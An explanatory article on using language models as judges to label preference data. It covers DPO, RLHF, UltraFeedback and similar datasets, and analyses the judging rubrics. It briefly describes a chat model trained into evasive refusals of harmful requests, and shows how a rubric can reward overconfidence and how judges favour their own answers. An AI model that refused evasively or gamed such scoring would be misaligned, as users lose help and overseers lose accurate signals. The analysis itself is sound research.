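# AI-generated preference data: using language models to rank answers for helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following

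## What a preference label is and how models came to supply it

A preference label marks which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, to steer it towards the kind of answer people want. Until 2022, people supplied nearly all of the labels. Language models now supply many, including most of those in the popular public datasets, at a small fraction of the price.

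Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, the prompt might be "In one sentence, why is the sky blue?" One answer explains in a single sentence that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The other takes three sentences and wrongly attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. An annotator marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. The pair does not record that the rejected answer failed on both length and accuracy, or how much worse it was. If a language model chooses between the answers instead of a person, the result is called an AI label. The model is called the judge, and its prompt contains the question, the answers and some grading instructions.

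### From pairs to a trained model

To learn from such marks, developers need an assumption about how the quality of two answers relates to the choice between them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and sets the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

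The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82, so the judge should pick A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that only the difference matters. Adding ten to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the scores rank answers without showing whether any of them is good.

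A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, its estimate of r. In training, it scores both answers of a pair, and the penalty is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.20 if A is the chosen answer and 1.70 if A is the rejected one. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the total penalty, so its scores come to agree more closely with the labels. The finished reward model can score answers that nobody has labelled. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chat model produce answers with high scores, and add a second penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. When the labels come from humans, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

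Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from the start of training. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the frozen copy give it, where β is a constant that the developer sets. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in scores is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The sigmoid of that difference is 0.53, still well below 1, so the pair continues to push the model to widen the gap. DPO rewards only this gap, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. Plain DPO also gives a pair the same weight whether the chosen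 answer was slightly better or much better.

Both methods use the label regardless of where it came from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective (2026)* describes the move to AI labels as a single substitution, in which a model's probability of preferring answer A to answer B replaces a person's. The rest of the training can stay the same, which made the change easy to try.

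### Why models took over the labelling

Cost was the most obvious reason to use models for preference labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post. At the prices of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 could do it for about $0.06, including a short rationale and a second comparison with the summaries in reverse order. Google's commercial annotation service would have charged about $0.67. The gap has since grown. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at less than one cent.

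*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human preference pair costs $1.30, based on crowdworker costs from an earlier project, and that a synthetic helpfulness pair costs about one cent, including both writing and labelling the conversation. The researchers then trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on equal budgets of each kind of data. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human pairs, which barely changed the models' performance on helpfulness. At $13,000, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but on summarisation human data never caught up. Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two sources generally did worse than using the better source alone.

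The comparison somewhat favours the synthetic data, because a language model decided which answers won and the helpfulness test prompts came from the dataset whose structure the synthetic data copied. Still, the prices differ by a factor of about 100, so the synthetic data could be better value even if these effects were large.

Language models also supplied labels faster, which mattered mostly because developers change their minds about which answers to prefer. At Anthropic, crowdworkers had rewarded a chat model for evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model learned to shut such conversations down. To correct that with human labels, a developer has to write new instructions and collect another round of labels. If a language model is the judge, the developer can rewrite a sentence of the prompt and run it again. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) lists this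 shorter cycle among its reasons for using AI feedback.

The remaining reason for using AI labels was that human annotators' knowledge is limited. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) list knowledge, along with money and time, as a limit on human preference data, and they expect AI labels to improve as the models doing the judging improve. Bai and colleagues considered future systems that outperform the people supervising them. They argued that AI supervision could help with such systems if the supervisor's ability grows with that of the supervised system and the supervisor itself keeps to the intended goals. They also warned that AI supervision automates decisions further and may obscure them.

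### From Constitutional AI to the present

*Constitutional AI* gave the method its name, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), but replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The judge was given a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to pick the less harmful reply. The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label, so a label could be 70 to 30 as well as all or nothing. They collected 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 comparisons made by people, and they trained one reward model on the mixture. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than those trained on human labels alone. The experiment did not test whether a judge could also replace people on helpfulness.

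The following year, Lee and colleagues at Google addressed this by training one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then asking people to compare both with a baseline trained on neither. On summarisation, people preferred the human-label model to the baseline 73% of the time and the AI-label model 71%. On helpful dialogue, they did so 64% and 63% of the time. Neither difference between the two models was statistically significant. On harmlessness, people rated 88% of the AI-label model's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-label model. Because people did the final rating, the results don't depend on one model's judgement of another. However, the study covered only three tasks and used AI labels from a single family of models, Google's PaLM 2.

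A group led from Tsinghua University applied the method to general-purpose chat in UltraFeedback, a dataset released in October 2023. It covers about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers of open models had previously had little preference data that was both large and varied, although large companies had been training on such data for some time. For *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, first on synthetic conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They used no human annotation, and training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. The resulting model scored 7.34 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten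 times its size trained with human feedback.

The Allen Institute for AI used an expanded version of this recipe for Tülu 3, released in November 2024, and added on-policy answers, which come from the model about to be trained. In 2025 the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 dropped the judge. According to Lambert, they labelled answers by model size, taking the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that this shortcut helped only with DPO. In their own system, thirty models write answers, a continually updated reward model predicts which two differ most in quality, and a judge compares only those two. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from fixed selection rules with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

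The chip-maker NVIDIA used human annotators rather than a language model to label its HelpSteer datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give four reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. First, a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no more accurate than GPT-4, which picked the better answer in 86.0% of cases on RewardBench, a test for reward models, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels. Second, GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to resemble it, too highly. Third, OpenAI's terms of use restrict some commercial uses of its output. Fourth, hard questions in science, programming or languages other than English require specialists. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions worked on the dataset, which has about 40,000 samples, each labelled by three to five people.

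Wang and colleagues themselves consider RewardBench outdated and flawed, which weakens the accuracy argument. However, one flaw they describe is that GPT-4 decided some of the benchmark's correct answers, which would favor GPT-4 if anything. They had little direct evidence about specialists. They knew of no study comparing expert annotators with models acting as experts, and pointed out that leading AI companies were still hiring experts. HelpSteer3 was also the human dataset that overtook synthetic data at $13,000 in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues. That experiment assumed $1.30 per sample, but using several specialists for each sample presumably costs well over that, so the real break-even point would be higher.

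### Two kinds of ensemble and two uses of a judge

The literature on AI labels often refers to an "ensemble" of teachers, which can mean either of two arrangements. An answer pool is the set of models that write the competing answers, while a judge panel is several judges whose verdicts on the same answers are combined. Tunstall and colleagues describe their data as feedback "from an ensemble of teacher models", but they used an answer pool, with several models writing the answers and GPT-4 alone scoring them.

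A dataset's errors depend partly on whether it has a large answer pool or a panel of judges. UltraFeedback has answers from 17 models but no judge panel. A larger answer pool gives the judge more varied material, but if the judge favors long answers, that bias affects every label in the dataset. A panel can dilute one judge's bias if the other judges don't share it. Asking one judge many times doesn't have the same effect. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 verdicts on each pair from the same model and kept the majority choice, which evens out chance variation and the effect of answer order but leaves the model's consistent biases in place.

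A judge can be used in training, where its verdicts become labels and the trained model's behaviour shifts to fit them, or in evaluation, where it grades a finished model without changing it. Lambert thinks evaluation accounts for far more AI feedback than training, because more people test models than train them. The prompts for the two uses can be almost identical, but using the same model for both can bias the evaluation. GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's preference data and also graded its answers on MT-Bench, so part of Zephyr's lead over Llama 2 Chat may reflect a good fit to GPT-4's preferences. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this direct overlap by labelling with Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B and evaluating with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, though the two models may still share some preferences.

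## The pool of models that write the competing answers

A judge can rank only the answers it receives, so a preference dataset depends heavily on which prompts its developers choose and which models answer them. UltraFeedback drew its prompts and models from broad collections, largely at random. Later projects kept this approach but added newer models, more prompts, and answers from the model they were about to train.

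### How UltraFeedback collected its answers

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They sampled 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Another 10,000 came from UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrote simple instructions into harder ones. The other 24,000 or so came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks phrased as instructions; TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions; and FalseQA, a set of questions that contain false assumptions. The dataset has no follow-up questions, and the researchers did not set out to cover safety.

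Of the 17 models in the answer pool, three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten were descendants of Meta's LLaMA models, and four came from other open families. Four models, drawn at random, answered each prompt, which gave 255,864 answers. If every model was equally likely to be drawn, each answered about 15,000 prompts, and any two models had only about 2,800 prompts in common.

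The models drawn to answer a question about the best time to take vitamin D were Falcon-40B, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM-13B. Falcon wrote two sentences and got 3 out of 5 for instruction-following. GPT-4, which was also the judge, gave its own short answer a 4 because it lacked detail. The longer answers from Llama 2 and UltraLM both got a 5, although UltraLM has only 13 billion parameters.

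### Principles that vary the answers

Each answer also depended on a "principle", an instruction in the model's system prompt. Cui and colleagues wrote one principle for each of four aims, and GPT-4 wrote ten more versions of each. For helpfulness, the model should give accurate, relevant and engaging information, and for truthfulness, it must not make up facts. For honesty, it should admit when it doesn't know and mark doubtful claims with words such as "probably". For verbalised calibration, it should end its answer with a percentage showing how confident it is. The researchers picked a principle for each answer at random from those they had assigned to the prompt's source dataset, so the same model could sound confident on one prompt and hesitant on the next.

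In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues kept the first three aims but dropped calibration because they expected the judge to give lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. The judge is given the prompt and the answer but not the principle, so it cannot distinguish a model that is unsure from one that is following instructions. The same concern seems to apply to the honesty principle, which they kept, because it also calls for hedging. In their printed examples, the labels on the honesty and truthfulness texts are swapped. This should not affect the overall mix of answers, since each answer is assigned one of the three aims at random.

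### Does mixing model sizes separate style from quality?

If one family of models usually opens with a friendly greeting and answers in numbered lists, and its answers usually win, a reward model trained on those labels could learn to reward greetings and lists because they predict the winner. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent such spurious correlations by including several sizes of the same family. For example, if a family's small version loses 70% of its comparisons, its large version wins 70%, and both appear equally often, answers in the family's style win half the time, so the style alone doesn't predict the winner.

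The models' scores support only part of this argument. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, so a family with several sizes covers a range of quality. However, only eight of the 17 models belong to a family that clearly does so: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, three of WizardLM and two of UltraLM. Most of the others are the only members of their family in the pool. The two GPT models scored highest on all four criteria, and a random draw of four models includes at least one of them about 43% of the time. Because the pool has no weak GPT model, anything distinctive about GPT's style predicts a high score.

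The argument has problems even within a model family. The Llama 2 Chat models received relatively high scores for honesty, which Cui and colleagues attribute to their training with human feedback. The family's style could therefore predict a good honesty score at every size. A large model may also write longer or better-organised answers than a small one from the same family, in which case style would still correlate with quality.

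Mixing sizes probably weakens the link between style and quality for some model families, but it can't remove it from the dataset as a whole. Cui and colleagues did not test the effect directly by comparing reward models trained on pools with and without the mix of sizes. They argue that their reward model doesn't use length as a shortcut, citing an example in which it scored a correct answer about Python above a longer, partly wrong one. A single example is weak evidence.

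### Newer and larger pools

A fixed pool soon goes out of date. For the preference data in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, added stronger models, and substituted open models for those no longer available, such as WizardLM. Models trained with DPO on their best data scored higher on average than those trained on UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points at eight billion parameters and 3.3 points at 70 billion. They suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it.

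The new data also had more prompts and a newer judge, GPT-4o, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the pool. In a closer test, Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts of three existing datasets, including UltraFeedback, and generated new answers and labels. Models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals, but because the labels changed along with the answers, this test doesn't isolate the effect of the pool either.

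ActiveUltraFeedback has a pool of 30 open-weight models from 12 families, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The pool contains none of OpenAI's models, which avoids the restrictions on commercial use that worried HelpSteer3's developers, but some of the open models also have restrictions. Cohere's Command A, for example, has a non-commercial licence. All 30 models answer each of the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts that the researchers used, producing about 1.8 million answers. Generating them took an estimated 600 hours of graphics-processor time.

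Melikidze and colleagues also tested how much of this pool they needed. They built datasets from four versions of the pool, trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO, and measured the gain on four benchmarks. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Answer pool | Maths (GSM8K) | Instruction-following (IFEval) | TruthfulQA | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
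| All 30 models | +6.0 | +1.9 | +12.9 | +24.0 | +11.2 |
| 15 largest | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +5.9 | +1.7 |
| 15 smallest | +5.0 | +3.6 | +10.0 | +10.5 | +7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +7.0 | +2.5 | +11.4 | +15.2 | +9.0 |

A pool of the 15 largest models, all with at least 27 billion parameters, did much worse than a pool of the 15 smallest. The ten-model pool did about as well as the full pool on the first three benchmarks, with an average gain of 7.0 points against 6.9, and did worse only on AlpacaEval 2. Developers could therefore generate a third as many answers with little loss in performance outside chat.

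Melikidze and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the number of models. In this experiment, diversity mainly means a wide range of quality, since they grouped the models by size and not by family or style. Their method also selects pairs with a large quality gap, so it was bound to do poorly with a pool that had no weak models. A method that picked pairs at random might depend less on weak models.

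### More prompts or more pairs

Lambert and colleagues enlarged preference datasets in two ways, by adding new prompts and by making more pairs from existing answers. Adding unique prompts noticeably improved the trained model on several benchmarks. UltraFeedback has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and four answers form six pairs, so they could expand it to as many as 383,000 pairs without adding prompts. On average, the model trained on all 383,000 pairs did no better than the one trained on 64,000, and it scored slightly lower on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading-comprehension test DROP. This may be because the extra pairs contain no new tasks and mostly repeat answers the model has already seen.

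The researchers also tested whether prompts should be new to the model. Before preference training, a model usually learns to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers compared 100,000 prompts used in that stage with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, but the effect was not entirely consistent. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, reused prompts alone worked better than reused and unused prompts together. The final dataset of 271,409 pairs for the eight-billion-parameter model therefore left out about 83,000 unused WildChat prompts.

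Prompts written for a particular skill also had mixed results. Lambert and colleagues made separate sets for precise instruction-following, maths and coding. Only the instruction-following set improved its target skill, and the other two slightly lowered the average score. For the instruction-following set, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original, instead of one drawn from a pool. This guarantees a specific fault, which an answer from a randomly drawn model might not have.

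Developers can also use the pool to choose prompts. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected answers to each prompt from five models, had a judge score them from 0 to 9, and calculated the variance of the scores. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less produced better training data than those with higher variance. The researchers attribute this to the finer distinctions these prompts teach. They also tried prompts that included earlier turns of conversation, which UltraFeedback lacks, and found only a marginal gain on the second turn of MT-Bench.

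### Benchmark questions among the prompts

UltraFeedback's prompts include every question from TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark. A model trained on the original dataset has therefore been trained on the test questions, along with answers that a judge has ranked. Cui and colleagues planned to use TruthfulQA to assess honesty partly because its reference answers make the judge's task easier, so the labels may also leak information from those answers.

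Cui and colleagues checked for overlap with test data only in the three test sets on which they evaluated their own models. They searched for matching sequences of 13 words, removed 48 cases, and advised other users to check their own benchmarks. They list TruthfulQA among the subjects on which their trained model scored higher, but this result is hard to interpret because the training data included TruthfulQA questions.

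TruthfulQA scores for models trained on the original dataset are probably too high, but it is unclear by how much. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the leaked questions. Lambert and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback that excludes them. Melikidze and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a decontaminated version, and its TruthfulQA score still rose from 46.8% to 52.3%. Preference training can thus raise the score without leaked questions, so a rise doesn't prove that a model benefited from the leak.

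### Answers from the model in training

Off-policy answers come from models other than the one being trained, so they may contain mistakes that model would never make and lack ones it often makes. For a newly trained model, all of UltraFeedback's answers are off-policy. On-policy answers come from the model being trained and show its actual behaviour, but developers have to generate and label them again for every new model.

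Lambert and colleagues compared three datasets with the same prompts. The first had only off-policy answers, which come from models other than the one in training. The second paired an answer from the model in training with one from another model, and the third mixed both kinds of pair. Including on-policy answers improved average performance over the purely off-policy data. The final data still had fewer on-policy pairs (19,444) than off-policy pairs (96,911) for prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning.

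Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the benefit of on-policy data depends on the model. They trained five models with DPO in two rounds and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy data were UltraFeedback's answers ("pool" in the table), and the on-policy data were answers the model had just written ("own"). PairRM, a small model built to compare answers, labelled both kinds so that the standard was the same. The table shows length-corrected win rates, in per cent, against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.

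| Model | Start | Pool | Own | Pool, pool | Pool, own | Own, pool | Own, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B before DPO | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

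In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from the pool's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the pool's. But after a round on the pool's answers, Zephyr improved by another 12.5 points with its own answers and by only 3.0 with more of the pool's. The three weakest models did better with the pool throughout, though their scores are so low that differences of a point or two may not mean much.

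Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, a model rarely writes good answers, so comparing its own answers teaches it little about what a good one looks like, and it needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, it can write good answers, and quality matters more than variety. To check this, they trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr, but at first they added 5.4 points, close to the 5.6 from Zephyr's own answers. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, far more than a second round on UltraFeedback did. Variety and quality therefore seem to explain part of the difference, independently of which model wrote the answers.

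The researchers also propose a test for choosing between the two kinds of data that takes little compute. For each prompt, PairRM compares two of the model's own answers with two from the pool, and whichever source wins more often supplies the training data. At the start, Llama-3's answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and in each case the winning source was the one that helped the model most. After a round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, but the pool's answers still helped it more, so the test picked the wrong source.

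These results are compatible with those from Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues started from a capable model, so on-policy answers should help under the two-stage account. They also paired each on-policy answer with one from another model, which kept some of the pool's variety, whereas Sun and colleagues compared the model's answers with each other. He and colleagues, who started from the same supervised Tülu 3 model, likewise recommend a mixture. For each prompt, they gathered four answers from the model itself and four from others. Their method of choosing pairs raised average scores by 2.5 points, but that figure combines the effect of the mixture with the effects of choosing pairs by quality gap and requiring both answers to be good.

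## What the four criteria ask a judge to measure

Once the models in the pool have answered a prompt, a judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Each criterion has a rubric, a short text in the judge's prompt that defines the criterion and describes what earns each score. These definitions only roughly match the everyday meanings of the words, so the answer "I don't know" can get 5 for truthfulness but only 3 for honesty.

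Cui et al. wrote the rubrics for UltraFeedback. Lambert et al. and Melikidze et al. later reused them with few changes, so GPT-4, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B have all judged answers by nearly the same definitions. The table paraphrases the version Lambert et al. used.

| Score | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant to the prompt | Serious errors or invented content | Completely unreliable | Confident and entirely wrong |
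| 2 | Deals with one aspect, poorly | Errors that may confuse | Nearly half false or invented | Confident with major errors, or hedged and entirely wrong |
| 3 | Meets the goal or the restrictions but not both, or deviates slightly | Correct and useful | True overall, with some misunderstanding | "I don't know" or a refusal; confident with minor errors; hedged with significant errors |
| 4 | Minor deviations | Accurate and extensive | Slight errors that leave the main point intact | Correct but hedged, or minor errors with vague doubt |
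| 5 | Meets every requirement | Accurate and in-depth | No false or invented content | Correct and confident, or minor errors with doubt in the right places |

### How each scale works

For instruction-following, the judge separates the prompt's goal from its restrictions, such as a style, format or method. In the prompt "In one sentence, why is the sky blue?", the goal is an explanation and the restriction is the one-sentence length. An answer that meets one but neglects the other gets a 3. Answers with "slight" deviations also get a 3, while those with "minor" ones get a 4, with no explanation of the difference, so two careful judges could easily disagree by a point.

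Helpfulness combines correctness with informativeness. An answer with errors gets one of the two lowest scores, however comprehensive it is, and the higher scores depend on depth. The judge also notes whether the answer is clear and relevant, whether it gives useful and comprehensive information, and whether it avoids padding and repetition. The scale favours comprehensiveness over brevity. A 4 requires extensive information, so a short answer with no faults may get only a 3.

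For truthfulness, the judge looks for three types of hallucination (false or invented content): conflicts with established knowledge, departures from the prompt or the material supplied with it, and contradictions within the answer. The judge lists the types it finds and then rates their extent. The scale mixes the amount of false content with its importance. If a ten-sentence answer about a medicine gets only the dose wrong, the judge could give it a 4 because little of it is false, or a lower score because the dose is important.

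For honesty, the judge compares how confident the answer sounds with how correct it is. Signs of uncertainty include words such as "probably", a refusal to answer, and a stated confidence percentage. An answer with none of these counts as confident. The rubric divides percentages into five bands, from "low" to "high", but the scores distinguish only confident answers from unconfident ones. The rubric therefore doesn't make clear how to treat a stated confidence of 50%.

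Creative writing fits these scales poorly. Lambert and colleagues let the judge mark honesty as not applicable to creative writing, but not truthfulness, even though fiction contains invented people and events. Melikidze and colleagues require a whole number from 1 to 5 for every criterion, so their judge must score even a poem for honesty.

### Hard cases

The next table scores different answers to the question about the sky by applying the rubrics literally. The last two rows use a question with a false premise, "In one sentence, how does the sea make the sky blue?" A range means the rubric leaves room for interpretation.

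| Answer | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in one sentence | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Correct, in one sentence full of hedges | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Correct, but in three sentences | 3 | 3–4 | 5 | 5 | 16–17 |
| "I don't know", or a polite refusal | 1–3 | 1–2 | 5 | 3 | 10–13 |
| "The sky reflects the sea" | 3–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6–8 |
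| False premise: corrects it | 3–5 | 3 | 3–5 | 5 | 14–18 |
| False premise: accepts it | 3–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6–8 |

If a model answers "I don't know" when asked why the sky is blue, the answer gets full marks for truthfulness because it contains no false claim about the sky. No score on the helpfulness scale fits it, since the two lowest describe errors and a 3 requires useful information, so the judge has to improvise. For honesty, it gets a 3 whether or not the model knows the answer. Almost any current model can explain why the sky is blue, so "I don't know" is probably a false description of the model, but the judge has no way to take that into account.

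A polite refusal gets the same scores. The honesty rubric lists refusal as a sign of uncertainty, so a refusal on principle looks the same as one caused by a lack of knowledge.

The confident falsehood has the right format and subject, so it may get a 5 for instruction-following. A judge that treats a correct explanation as part of the goal would score it lower. The false premise creates a similar problem, because an answer that explains how the sea colours the sky follows the literal instruction better than one that objects.

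The truthfulness rubric makes this worse because an answer that corrects the premise introduces facts that conflict with the prompt, even though it agrees with established knowledge. Such conflicts are the second type of hallucination on the judge's list. A sensible judge would ignore the literal wording and give a 5. Cui and colleagues included the FalseQA questions specifically to encourage truthfulness, so they presumably wanted models to correct false premises.

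### Faults that count more than once

Compared with the correct one-sentence answer, the confident falsehood loses two points for helpfulness, four for truthfulness and four for honesty. The three-sentence answer loses two points for instruction-following and may gain one for helpfulness, because it has room for more detail. If a developer averages the four scores, a factual error can count five to ten times as much as a formatting error. Factual errors usually matter more, but this ratio results from overlap between the rubrics, which don't set it explicitly.

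Melikidze and colleagues report results that fit this imbalance. They tested their judge, which averages the four criteria, on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Using Qwen3-235B, the judge scored 85.1% on factuality but only 36.9% on precise instruction-following, which tests whether a judge can recognise when an answer obeys exact constraints. Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that gives a single overall score, got 84.4% and 65.6% in the same categories.

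An answer that breaks a constraint can still rank higher, because the break directly lowers only one of the judge's four scores and small differences in the other three can outweigh it. The judge may also be bad at checking constraints, such as a paragraph's word count. Testing its instruction-following score on its own would help separate these explanations.

### Does the honesty score measure honesty?

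An answer is truthful if it is factually correct, and honest, in the ordinary sense, if it matches what its author believes. Someone who sincerely repeats a common misconception is honest but wrong, and someone who tries to lie may accidentally say something true.

Cui and colleagues define honesty partly in terms of the model's knowledge of itself: it should know what it does and doesn't know, and express uncertainty. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, similarly want a model to refuse to answer when it lacks knowledge. Both descriptions refer to the state of the model that writes the answer, but the judge sees only the text. To treat its score as a measure of honesty, one needs an argument like this:

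1. An answer is honest if the confidence it expresses matches the confidence of the model that wrote it.
2. The wording of the answer shows how much confidence it expresses.
3. The judge can tell whether the answer is correct.
4. Correctness indicates what the model believed, because models are usually confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong.
5. Therefore, comparing expressed confidence with correctness measures honesty.

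The first premise is reasonable but narrow. An answer could get a 5 and still mislead by leaving something out, even if the model is rightly confident of every sentence in it.

The second premise holds when a model's wording reflects its confidence, but hedges have other causes. In UltraFeedback, for example, a model may have hedged partly because the honesty principle encouraged it. A lack of hedges is also weak evidence of confidence, since a model may write assertively regardless of how confident it is.

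The third premise depends on what the judge knows and whether it has a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with. Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA and FLAN for assessing honesty, and both have reference answers. Lambert and colleagues kept the rubric's requirement to compare answers with "ground truth", but their prompt template has places only for the instruction and the answers. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback likewise receives only the prompt and one answer.

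Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned the same error as the model that wrote the answer, it will give the confident false answer a 5 and a confident correct answer a 1. Reference answers would reduce this problem for factual questions, but many chatbot prompts have no single correct answer.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and reference answers don't help with it. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data and be confident in it. If it states the misconception plainly, it gets a 1, the same score as a model that made the claim knowing it was false. A model that guesses correctly gets a 5.

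### Why the rubric can reward overconfidence

A judge can't tell from a single answer what a model believed. Averaging over thousands of answers makes luck matter less, but it could favour a model whose stated confidence matches its real chances of being right only if the rubric rewarded accurate expressions of confidence. A short calculation shows that the rubric often rewards inaccurate ones instead.

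Suppose that a model has a probability p of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong, and that the judge applies the rubric exactly. The model has three options:

- A confident answer gets 5 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, for an average of 1 + 4p.
- A hedged answer gets 4 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 2 + 2p.
- "I don't know" always gets 3.

If p is 0.5, all three average 3. Above 0.5, the confident answer scores highest, and below 0.5, "I don't know" does. A model that is 70% sure would average 3.8 by sounding certain and 3.4 by hedging. To get the highest average score, a model should answer confidently when it is more than 50% sure and say "I don't know" when it is less sure, so it never gains by hedging.

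The result is different for minor errors. A mostly correct answer with a minor error gets a 3 if it sounds confident, a 4 if it expresses vague doubt, and a 5 if it expresses doubt in the right places. If q is the probability of a minor error and the answer is otherwise correct, a confident answer averages 5 − 2q and a vaguely hedged one gets a 4 either way, so vague hedging scores higher on average when q is above 0.5. The rubric can therefore encourage a model to flag the weak points in a long answer, but not to report how sure it is of a simple fact.

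Other scoring rules avoid this problem. The Brier score, which forecasters often use, penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model gets the best average score by stating its true probability of being right. But the Brier score requires numerical probabilities, and few people want to read a percentage after every sentence.

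In practice, the honesty score mainly measures accuracy, with an adjustment for tone. A confident answer scores four points higher if it is entirely correct than if it is entirely wrong, while adding hedges usually changes the score by one point. The adjustment still has some value because it gives a false statement a higher score when the answer hedges, which makes it less likely to mislead a reader. The truthfulness rubric scores the statement the same with or without hedges.

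A better test of honesty would need evidence about the model that wrote the answer. For example, researchers could ask it the same question many times. If the answers vary widely but each sounds certain, their wording overstates the model's confidence. This requires far more computation than judging one answer, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still appear confident.

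### How judges treat expressed doubt

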